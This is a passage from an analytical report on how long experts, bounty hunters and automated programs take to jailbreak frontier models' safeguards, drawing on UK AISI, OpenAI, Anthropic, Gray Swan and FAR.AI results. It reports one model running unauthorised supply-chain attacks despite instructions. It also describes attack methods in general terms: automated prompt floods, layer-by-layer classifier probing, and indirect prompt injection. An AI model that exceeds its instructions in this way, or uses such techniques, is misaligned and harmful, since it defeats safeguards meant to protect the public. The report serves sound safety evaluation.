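Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one underlying model released in two forms. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners. Fable 5 has classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological requests, as earlier Claude models did, and new ones that restrict advanced biological research. Anthropic added the new classifiers because it concluded that the model could probably help well-resourced experts develop new weapons.

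A report of how long it took to jailbreak Fable 5 in biology would therefore need to specify which classifiers the attack defeated. A user who got Fable 5's help with a legitimate but advanced experiment would have bypassed the newer restriction, but might be no closer to getting instructions for a weapon. Testers who disagreed about whether this was a success could report very different times for the same model.

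The date of the test would matter too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with very broad biology rules rather than delay access by weeks or months, and it added exceptions later. Those exceptions may give attackers more ways to disguise a harmful request, so a jailbreak time measured at launch might not apply to the revised rules.

The system card's section on robustness testing, which includes work by UK AISI, is in its cybersecurity chapter. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it says this in an account of the cyber classifier and gives no times. OpenAI's 2026 figure for GPT-5.6, a catch rate of 94.8% on difficult biology examples, comes from another fixed test and does not show how long an attacker would need.

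UK AISI's biological tests continued in 2026. A New York Times article carried by The Indian Express describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused at first. The team's software then sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually provided a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The reporters withheld the chatbot's name for safety reasons and did not say how long the attack took.

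The demonstration shows that the safeguards failed on a very serious request, but not that the same attack would have worked on a wide range of others. The effort it took is also hard to compare with seven hours of expert work, because software sent the prompts. On an ordinary account, thousands of suspicious prompts would have given the developer many chances to notice the attack and ban the user before it succeeded.

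## Expert hours against cyber-misuse safeguards

In cybersecurity, honest users often need the same help as criminals, whereas few biologists have a legitimate reason to ask how to make an anthrax weapon. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks, and a criminal could use the same instructions the testers need. OpenAI calls cyber activities "fundamentally dual-use" and gives penetration testing, malware analysis and the search for software flaws as examples.

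### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

If the cooking company worries that someone will use its assistant to poison a dinner guest, it could stop the assistant from explaining how to tell a death cap from an edible mushroom. But foragers ask the same question to avoid poisoning themselves. A classifier that reads only the question cannot distinguish the two users, so the company has to either help some poisoners or turn away the foragers.

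For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tries to separate attackers from defenders partly by the scale of the work. Ordinary users are allowed to get help finding flaws in code when a person leads the search, but not to have the model run a long search on its own or combine several flaws to attack someone else's live systems. A single step can look the same in permitted and prohibited work, so a classifier may have to follow a whole session to tell them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists users who spread individually permissible steps over several sessions or accounts as one of the threats.

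These sessions can be long because the model often works as an agent, using tools and carrying out many steps by itself. One of UK AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in seven out of ten attempts.

The longer a session lasts, the more likely a false alarm is to interrupt it. If a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless exchange in 1,000, it will interrupt about 18% of honest sessions that last 200 exchanges (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). To bring this down to 2%, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000, and a classifier that blocks less usually misses more attacks. Long sessions also give the safeguards more chances to catch an attacker who lacks a universal jailbreak.

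OpenAI therefore also relies on knowing who the user is. Its Daybreak programme gives verified defenders more help than ordinary users. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completes 2.4% of test tasks that ask for code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a level of access for defenders. In November 2026 OpenAI also introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes. A criminal who took over a defender's account could get much of this help without a jailbreak. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among its threats and requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security. Jailbreak times do not measure how well this security works.

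It is less clear that attackers need less time in cyber than in biology. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 had a miss rate nearly four times as high on difficult cyber examples as on biology ones. However, when OpenAI tested Sol's trained refusals alone against automated jailbreaks, Sol refused 59% of the cyber prompts and only 10% of those in the severe biology category. The cyber and biology sets contain different prompts, so neither comparison is decisive. UK AISI's times are also similar, at over seven hours for the later of its two biology systems and six hours for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

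### Six hours on GPT-5.5

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. OpenAI had added restrictions on large automated searches for flaws and on combining flaws into longer attacks. According to OpenAI, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak produced forbidden help on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in agent sessions with many turns.

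OpenAI does not say how many queries it supplied, which makes "every" hard to interpret. If an attack's true success rate is *s*, it succeeds on all of *n* independent queries with probability *s*ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% confidence lower limit on *s* of 0.05^(1/*n*). A perfect result on 30 queries therefore shows a success rate of at least 90%, and one on 300 queries at least 99%. Even at 99%, an attack would usually fail at least once over 100 independent exchanges. The agent sessions are more informative than a perfect score on single questions because they directly tested whether the attack kept working.

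OpenAI also does not say how many people worked on the attack, how much of the safeguards they could see or whether it had switched off account bans. The six-hour figure comes from a single search, so under the constant-rate model the true average could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 240 hours.

OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the test. According to OpenAI, UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem, which may have affected only the testers' copy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* instead places the problem in the deployed version, so it may also have affected the public. Either way, the six hours apply to safeguards that OpenAI later changed, and neither account gives a time for the final ones.

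OpenAI also ran campaigns with other outside red-teamers. It reports that the final configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that these campaigns had found and verified. As with the biology patches, this does not show how long it would take to find a new one.

### Repeated rounds on GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds of attack and repair, as they had for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI confirms that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the model's launch in the summer of 2026, often within hours.

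Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long agent tasks, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. They also appeared to leave its abilities intact on public tests of offensive hacking.

By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. OpenAI does not report that UK AISI retested the safeguards afterwards. UK AISI expected that more red-teaming would find similar jailbreaks, and OpenAI said it would continue testing with the institute.

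An unbroken run of successes can put an upper limit on the average effort, much as an unsuccessful search puts a lower limit on it. Suppose three 20-hour rounds each had the same chance *q* of producing a jailbreak, and all three did. The chance of that is *q*³, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.37, so *q* is at least 0.37 at 95% confidence. In the constant-rate model, *q* = 1 − exp(−20/*m*), where *m* is the average number of hours to find a jailbreak, so *m* is at most about 44 hours. With six successful rounds, the limit would fall to about 21 hours.

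OpenAI doesn't publish the number or length of the rounds, so outsiders can't calculate the real limit. The calculation also treats the rounds as equally difficult, although OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between them. If the last round was the hardest, the time it took would be the most useful to know.

UK AISI had extensive grey-box access. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the monitor's step-by-step reasoning, and it saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. For example, if an attack has to pass three layers and one attempt in ten gets past each layer, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can see which layer failed, work on one layer at a time and keep the parts that succeed, the average falls to 30. Real layers may interfere with one another, so the saving may be smaller,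 but jailbreak times measured with this feedback could still be far shorter than an ordinary user would need.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, 1,500 attacks assembled from publicly documented techniques had produced no universal jailbreak of Sol. This is consistent with UK AISI's success against the same model, because UK AISI's experts could invent new attacks and watch how the safeguards responded.

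Four private firms also attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI let them see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. To count as universal, an attack first had to produce forbidden output on several examples. OpenAI then examined the attacks on longer tests, because it cared most about attacks that worked in agent sessions. OpenAI says it mitigated all the firms' findings before launch, but it doesn't say how many findings there were or how many hours the firms spent.

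Many of the firms' red-teamers had tested earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI values this experience because the testers already know its rules and can improve their techniques from one launch to the next. But that improvement also makes their times harder to compare across models, as it did in the biology tests.

### Results for the GPT-6 models

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Four private firms attacked its safeguards before launch. OpenAI reports that, as of 3 September 2026, the firms had found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

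To meet those criteria, an attack had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's rules forbid and leave the model capable enough to carry it out. For cyber, OpenAI measured the loss of capability with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. OpenAI does not say how many attacks the firms found that unlocked forbidden answers but weakened the model too much to qualify.

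The number of hours is also missing. If each firm had spent 80 hours, as FAR.AI did on GPT-5, the rule of three would give a lower limit of about 107 hours on the average time to find a qualifying jailbreak, compared with about 11 hours if each had spent eight.

OpenAI's red-teamers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then introduced mitigations. Unlike ordinary users, the red-teamers could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules. OpenAI also retried older cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of known attacks, but none produced a successful exploit on the benchmark.

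OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards contains no UK AISI jailbreak test, and none of the posts listed on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 announces a jailbreak time for Astra. The strongest published number is a refusal rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker trying prompts from this set at random would need an average of about 12 attempts to get a first success with Astra, and between two and three with Sol.

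OpenAI ran this test without its classifiers and other production safeguards, so neither number measures the work needed to break the deployed product. The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage over older models, because automated attackers wrote the prompts to get past GPT models. OpenAI says the older models scored low because the prompts were designed to jailbreak them. It took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to test whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attackers.

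A second test comes closer to measuring effort. Automated attackers talk with the model over several turns, adjust to its answers and get a fixed number of attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust than Sol, including over longer sessions.

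Newer models do not always have stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September, use the safeguards built for their GPT-5.6 counterparts, although their trained refusals are stronger. Resistance can also fall from one release to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", and says this only partly mitigated the problem.

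Some widely reported times for these models don't measure jailbreaking effort. The five hours in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* is the model's fastest time to break into a simulated company network. UK AISI tested a version without the public product's cyber guardrails. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error also gave the model more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended.

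Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. UK AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers and was studying what the model would do unasked. The result shows why the safeguards matter, but it doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to defeat them.

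### Whether the cyber figures form a trend

| System | Testers | Reported view of the safeguards | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Not stated | Six hours of expert work | A universal jailbreak; UK AISI could not verify the fix |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Exact rules, monitor's reasoning, classifier labels | Often "within hours" | Universal jailbreaks in every round up to launch |
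| GPT-5.6 family | Four private firms | Monitor's reasoning, classifier labels | Over a month; hours not stated | OpenAI says it mitigated all findings |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms | Feedback on blocking at each stage | Not stated | No jailbreak met the severity criteria |

The times did not clearly rise between GPT-5.5 and Sol. Trained refusals did not measurably improve either. GPT-5.5 refused 57% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts and Sol refused 59%, a difference within the margin of error. But OpenAI had added activation classifiers and fixed weaknesses that its automated searches found. These changes may have done little to slow experts who could watch the safeguards operate. Or they may have slowed the testers a lot, while UK AISI's experience with GPT-5.5, or better access, saved a similar amount of time.

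The closest comparison between Sol and Astra comes from the private firms. They produced findings that OpenAI had to mitigate on the GPT-5.6 models, but nothing that met the severity criteria on Astra. Those criteria may have excluded some attacks that would have counted as findings before. The firms may also have had less information when testing Astra, since OpenAI mentions feedback on blocking decisions but not access to the monitor's reasoning. Given this result and the higher refusal rate, Astra was probably harder to jailbreak at launch, but we can't estimate from the result how many more hours an expert would need.

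To establish a trend, the same kind of testers would have to attack each system with the same access and requests, and record the time of every discovery. Under the constant-rate model, two independent discoveries on each system would be enough to distinguish an observed tenfold difference in average time from luck, at 95% confidence. An observed doubling would require about 17 discoveries on each. UK AISI's rounds on Sol may already have produced several discovery times, but OpenAI changed the safeguards between rounds, so these would not be repeated measurements of one system.

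## Bounties and public contests

Bounties pay outsiders mainly for results, whereas timed tests pay a few experts for their hours. With a bounty, a developer can have hundreds of people attack its safeguards without hiring them. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for biological jailbreaks, and Gray Swan holds public contests in which people attack several companies' models at once.

### How a bounty works

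Suppose the cooking company offers $10,000 for a universal baking jailbreak. An open competition would attract the most attackers, but it would also encourage strangers to practise getting forbidden recipes, so the company takes applications and admits 200 people. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which announced a bounty for ChatGPT agent, asked applicants for their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited red-teamers it already trusted.

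The 200 participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to tell anyone what they tried or found. They get access to the assistant and a list of ten forbidden questions. To win, a participant must find one prompt that works on all ten questions, starting from an empty chat.

When someone submits an attack, the company has to decide whether the answers it produced are good enough. Sharma and colleagues automated this step in Anthropic's bounty. They collected answers from a model without safeguards, listed the key facts those answers usually contained, and had another model count how many appeared in each submission. If the answers about puff pastry from a model without safeguards contain eight of the listed facts on average, a submission with four would pass.

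Finally, the company pays the winner and fixes the weakness. It reproduces the attack, works out which safeguard failed, and retrains the classifier or corrects the software around it. If this takes a month, other participants may find the same weakness in the meantime, so the company also needs a rule on whether to pay for it again.

A bounty reaches a wider range of attackers than a timed test with a handful of experts, and it tests whether a given sum of money is enough to produce a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker values an hour of work at *c* dollars, finds jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour, and would receive a prize of *V* dollars. Another hour of searching costs *c* and is worth about *rV*, so it is worthwhile only if *rV* is greater than *c*, which means the average search time, 1/*r* hours, must be less than *V*/*c*. At $100 an hour, a $10,000 prize attracts people who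 expect to succeed within about 100 hours, and a $25,000 prize raises the limit to 250.

Some people will search longer because they enjoy it or want recognition. But an unclaimed prize is still weak evidence about attackers who want the forbidden help itself and would spend far more than the prize to get it.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic ran the bounty for its classifier prototype through HackerOne. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 became active. It offered up to $15,000 for each report, depending on how many of the ten questions the attack answered.

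The participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours, and none met the bounty's threshold for a universal jailbreak. A real attacker could switch between techniques, so Sharma and colleagues also combined each participant's reports. By this measure, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions.

Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about how long people had worked. The rest comes to about $20 per estimated hour, or $12 to $28 across the 90% interval for the hours. An experienced red-teamer could probably have earned more elsewhere, and so had a financial reason to give up if the first few attempts failed. The survey money paid for fewer than 60 responses at $50 each, which is a small sample for calibrating the hours of 183 people.

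Many of the participants' prompts were also unlikely to produce anything useful. When Anthropic ran a random tenth of them on a model with no safeguards, only about 16% got a passing answer, compared with 0.5% when both classifiers were running. Sharma and colleagues think the rate without safeguards was low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The hours therefore include a lot of work on prompts that would have failed even without safeguards.

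The prototype also refused too much ordinary traffic to be practical. Anthropic then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, this version refused over 95% of the attacks, while the model refused 14% with its own training alone. But the bounty's participants never attacked this version, so their 4,720 hours are weak evidence of how long it would withstand human attackers.

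For about a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a system guarded by its classifiers. The challenge had eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that about 340 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a single universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

The private bounty had lasted longer and found no universal jailbreak, but both results could have occurred even if the systems were equally strong. If the true rate were one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a search of 4,720 hours would find none about 28% of the time (exp(−4,720/3,700)). The demonstration may also have been easier to beat, for example because its questions were different or its classifier was less strict.

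### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports how participants attacked a series of systems using eight CBRN questions. The older design had one classifier that read prompts and another that read replies without the prompts. Its replacement, an exchange classifier, reads each reply together with its prompt. A later two-stage system saves money by screening every exchange with a cheap classifier and passing suspicious ones to a more expensive one.

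The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | Four, at half detail | 27 hours on average for the four |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | One, at half detail | 100 hours |
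| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail | 33 hours on average for the five vulnerabilities |

The exchange classifier had about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query as the older design, but with only 15 vulnerabilities in total, chance could easily explain the difference. If the two systems were equally strong, each vulnerability would have a 226/921 chance of being found in the exchange classifier, and two or fewer would be found there about 25% of the time. Universal jailbreaks were almost equally frequent, at one per 174,000 queries on the older design and one per 226,000 on the exchange classifier.

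The discovery times include only the hours of people who succeeded, so the larger improvement they seem to show, from 27 hours to 100, may be misleading. If every participant gives up after 50 hours and a system takes 1,000 hours to break on average, the few who succeed will do so after about 25 hours on average, because a find is almost equally likely at any point in the 50 hours. With the same limit, a system that takes 10,000 hours to break will have about a tenth as many finds, but their average time will still be about 25 hours. Dividing the hours of all participants, including those who found nothing, by the number of finds gives a better comparison between systems.

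The final system combines the two-stage design with activation classifiers. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a trial that did not block users. Participants attacked it for more than 1,700 hours in total, and none got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. By the rule of three, attackers like these would need at least about 570 hours on average to find such a jailbreak, at 95% confidence.

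That is a harder target than the one in the table's first two rows, where half the detail was enough. An attack could get the model to answer all eight questions at half detail without contradicting the claim about the final system. Lost detail matters because attacks can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Because the damage varied so much, they expect that attackers could develop less damaging attacks.

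According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. This is direct evidence that a bounty can miss attacks that more skilled or better-equipped people would find. The footnote does not concern the final system, but the 1,700 hours spent on that system may also be a poor guide to how such people would fare against it.

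### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal biological jailbreaks. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes from the ChatGPT agent bounty but changed the task, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) changed the task again.

| System | Period | Task for one prompt | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Testing from 29 July 2025 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
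| GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | Ten biology and chemistry questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Applications from 23 April 2026; testing until 27 July 2026 | Five biology questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 and later models | Ongoing from 9 July 2026 | A predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

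The moderation condition made the task harder, since an attack that got every answer but set off a flag would no longer win. Cutting the number of questions from ten to five made it easier. An attack with an independent 90% chance of working on each question would succeed on all ten about 35% of the time and on all five about 59%. The earlier bounties also offered $10,000 to the first team that got every question answered using several different prompts. The GPT-5.5 terms mention only smaller awards for partial wins, at OpenAI's discretion. Because so much changed between bounties, even a full set of results would not show whether the models had become harder to jailbreak.

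None of OpenAI's announcements for these bounties includes results, the number of participants, how long they worked or whether anyone won. OpenAI did publish some results of UK AISI's testing in 2025.

The original terms of the GPT-5.5 bounty promised the prize only for the first universal jailbreak. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6, which weakly suggests that nobody had yet claimed the GPT-5.5 prize. But OpenAI may instead have decided to pay more than one winner. Even if the prize was unclaimed, nobody outside the company can tell how many hours participants had spent searching.

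OpenAI can achieve its stated purpose without publishing such figures. It said the GPT-5.5 bounty was meant to show whether a reproducible universal jailbreak existed after release, so that the company could learn from it and respond quickly. In its July announcement, OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about later changes in scope, so the public may not learn when a model such as GPT-6 Astra joins the programme.

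Paying only the first winner gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet. Someone who finds a second universal jailbreak may receive little or nothing for reporting it, but could save it for the next model's bounty. Anyone who had a GPT-5.5 jailbreak in June and waited until mid-July could have claimed twice as much. Waiting is risky, because OpenAI might fix the weakness or another participant might report it first. A developer that wants every jailbreak could pay for each distinct one, but it would then have to decide which attacks are just rewordings of the same technique.

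OpenAI's general safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the company refers interested researchers to the private campaigns it runs from time to time. People it does not admit to those campaigns have fewer options.

### What the Gray Swan contest counted

The largest published count of attacks comes from a contest that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by UK AISI and several leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from Gray Swan and UK AISI, reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

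The models worked as agents in 44 simulated scenarios, each with its own tools and rules. In one, a shopping assistant had information that its customer was 14 years old, so it was not allowed to buy them a gun. Participants could write to the agent directly or use an indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in something the agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%.

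Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge assessed each submission first, and human experts could review appeals. The UK and US government institutes coordinated the judging, so the developers did not grade attacks on their own products. Gray Swan divided $171,800 among participants according to how many successful attacks they made, how quickly they made them and whether they were the first to break a model.

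There were about 29 attempts for every success. A success was one broken rule in one scenario, not a universal jailbreak. An indirect prompt injection may not involve a malicious user asking for help, since it often makes an agent act against an innocent user.

The average also mixes the work of finding an attack with the work of reusing it. Suppose one participant needs 500 attempts to find a technique that works in 40 scenarios, and then two attempts in each scenario to score with it. That is 580 attempts for 40 successes, or about 15 per success, even though the technique took 500 attempts to find. Prizes based on the number of successes encourage such reuse.

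There is also no reliable way to convert attempts into hours. At one minute each, 1.8 million attempts would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 hours per participant. At ten seconds each, which is plausible for someone pasting variations of the same text, they would take 5,000 hours. A participant might also spend an evening planning a single attempt.

Some of the attacks came closer to being universal. One template, in which the attacker only had to replace the harmful task, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures would fall short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold, and neither measures how long the template took to develop.

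The contest provides better evidence about how much effort it takes to reuse attacks. Its organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. More capable models were not consistently harder to jailbreak.

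OpenAI's o3 entered the contest late, after participants had spent weeks learning what worked on the other models. The paper notes that the late entry may have inflated the measured success rate of attacks on o3. A ranking by success rate could therefore understate the robustness of models added later.

Gray Swan now holds similar contests regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of an indirect prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty in which people attack the agent software that companies deploy, rather than simulated versions. Reflection, which is co-sponsoring the bounty, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date.

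### The dispute over disclosure

The public may never find out if someone wins OpenAI's $50,000 prize. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that this secrecy protects developers' reputations more than it protects the public. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

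They object most strongly to NDAs with no end date. Anthropic's biology programme forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent, and OpenAI's terms cover all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company if they find that the same attack works on its model. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally kept a flaw private for a few months while the vendor fixed it, and could then publish.

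There are good reasons to keep some details of a successful jailbreak secret. Anyone who sees a working prompt can copy it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing one before the developer has fixed the weakness could cause serious harm. Publication can remain dangerous after the fix, because the same attack may work on other companies' models or, with small changes, on the repaired one. Publishing a model's harmful biological answers is also dangerous, because people would still have the information after the developer repaired its classifier. The grading criteria may also need to stay secret, because an answer key like the one Anthropic used lists the facts that make a harmful answer useful.

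These arguments support keeping prompts, answers and answer keys secret. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of participants, the hours they spent, the success threshold and the number of jailbreaks they found. Anthropic published all of these figures for its first bounty without publishing a working universal jailbreak. Such figures could show a malicious user that a model is easy to break, which might justify withholding them until after a fix, but not permanently.

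Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar division. Their preferred NDA would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. It would also let them inform governments and any other affected developer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's other main complaint is that developers grade the submissions themselves, often by rules they do not publish. A developer that accepts a universal jailbreak has to pay for it and can no longer say that nobody found one. Sharma and colleagues at least disclosed the apparent universal jailbreak they excluded from their results, so readers can disagree with that decision. If a developer publishes no results from a bounty, outsiders cannot know whether it rejected a similar case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and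 let participants appeal to an independent expert.

The terms may also keep some attackers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one interested person who wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". If many skilled people feel the same, a disproportionate share of the hours spent on the bounty will come from people who lose less by staying silent, such as those who don't publish research. There is no estimate of how many people the NDA deters.

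Outside the bounties, reporting a jailbreak can be difficult. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that its model had given detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says it does so because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

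Anthropic already has more open rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it adopted the open rules because of pressure after the US government's action against Fable 5, rather than because cyber risks are less severe. The timing fits their explanation, although openness is also easier to defend in cybersecurity, where publishing a software flaw can help people fix it.

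In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer. They compare it to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would publish how often researchers found jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. To show how much effort the jailbreaks took, it would also have to ask researchers to record their hours, including hours spent on failed attempts.

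## Automated search and the price of a jailbreak

A program can search for jailbreaks for hours without supervision. Expert hours are a poor measure of such a search, so testers count queries, usage fees or computing time instead. FAR.AI ranks models by usage fees, and OpenAI reports the computing time it spends attacking its own models.

### Why people and programs face different costs

Suppose a hobbyist combines known jailbreak techniques into thousands of possible attacks on the cooking assistant, and one combination in 500 works on most baking questions. If she tries them by hand at two minutes each, she needs nearly 17 hours on average to find one that works, which is about $1,670 of labour at $100 an hour. Using a program that tests each combination on eight questions, at five cents a question, would cost $200 on average, and the program can test many combinations at once.

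If none of the combinations works, the program will cost money for as long as it runs and find nothing. An expert who studies the assistant might still invent a new technique in five hours, for $500 of labour. Which search is cheaper therefore depends largely on whether someone has already written down the ideas that a successful attack needs.

Account bans can also change how automated search compares with searching by hand. The program asks 4,000 questions on average before it succeeds. If the assistant blocks nearly all of them and the company closes an account after every 25 blocked messages, the hobbyist needs about 160 accounts. Replacing them takes 80 hours, at half an hour each. Searching by hand uses about 20 accounts, because she sends one message per combination.

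### What FAR.AI tested

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly by adapting ideas from research papers, code repositories and online communities. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,500 of them on each model: 1,000 that a program picked at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer specified.

The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests in each domain. If it succeeded on at least four in a domain, FAR.AI tried it on 24 different requests from that domain. If it succeeded on half of those, FAR.AI tried it on the full set of 72. The screening should lose few good attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first screen about 97% of the time, if the graders made no mistakes.

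A combination counted as universal if it met the 75% threshold in at least one domain. FAR.AI ran the tests in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026, with these results for the four models in its ranking:

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
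| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Some requests needed no jailbreak. FAR.AI sent each of its 180 technical requests to the models ten times without any attack. Grok 4.5 gave a usable answer at least once for 15 of them, Gemini and Sol for one each, and Fable 5 for none.

### How FAR.AI calculated the prices

The $58 and $278 figures are FAR.AI's spending on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The averages include the cost of failed combinations, but not the labour of building the toolkit. If a criminal spent 200 hours building a similar toolkit, at $100 an hour, that would add about $20,000 to the cost of his first jailbreak.

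The blog post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. The technical results support a weaker claim, because an attack counted as a find if it was universal in at least one domain. Most random finds were universal in only one, and none of the 1,500 combinations was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

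For each domain, Timm and colleagues also calculate their standard estimate, which assumes an attacker who screens candidates before paying for full tests. If *c* is the cost of a request, *s* the share of candidates that pass the eight-request screen and *u* the share that also pass the full test, which takes 95 more requests, the estimate is:

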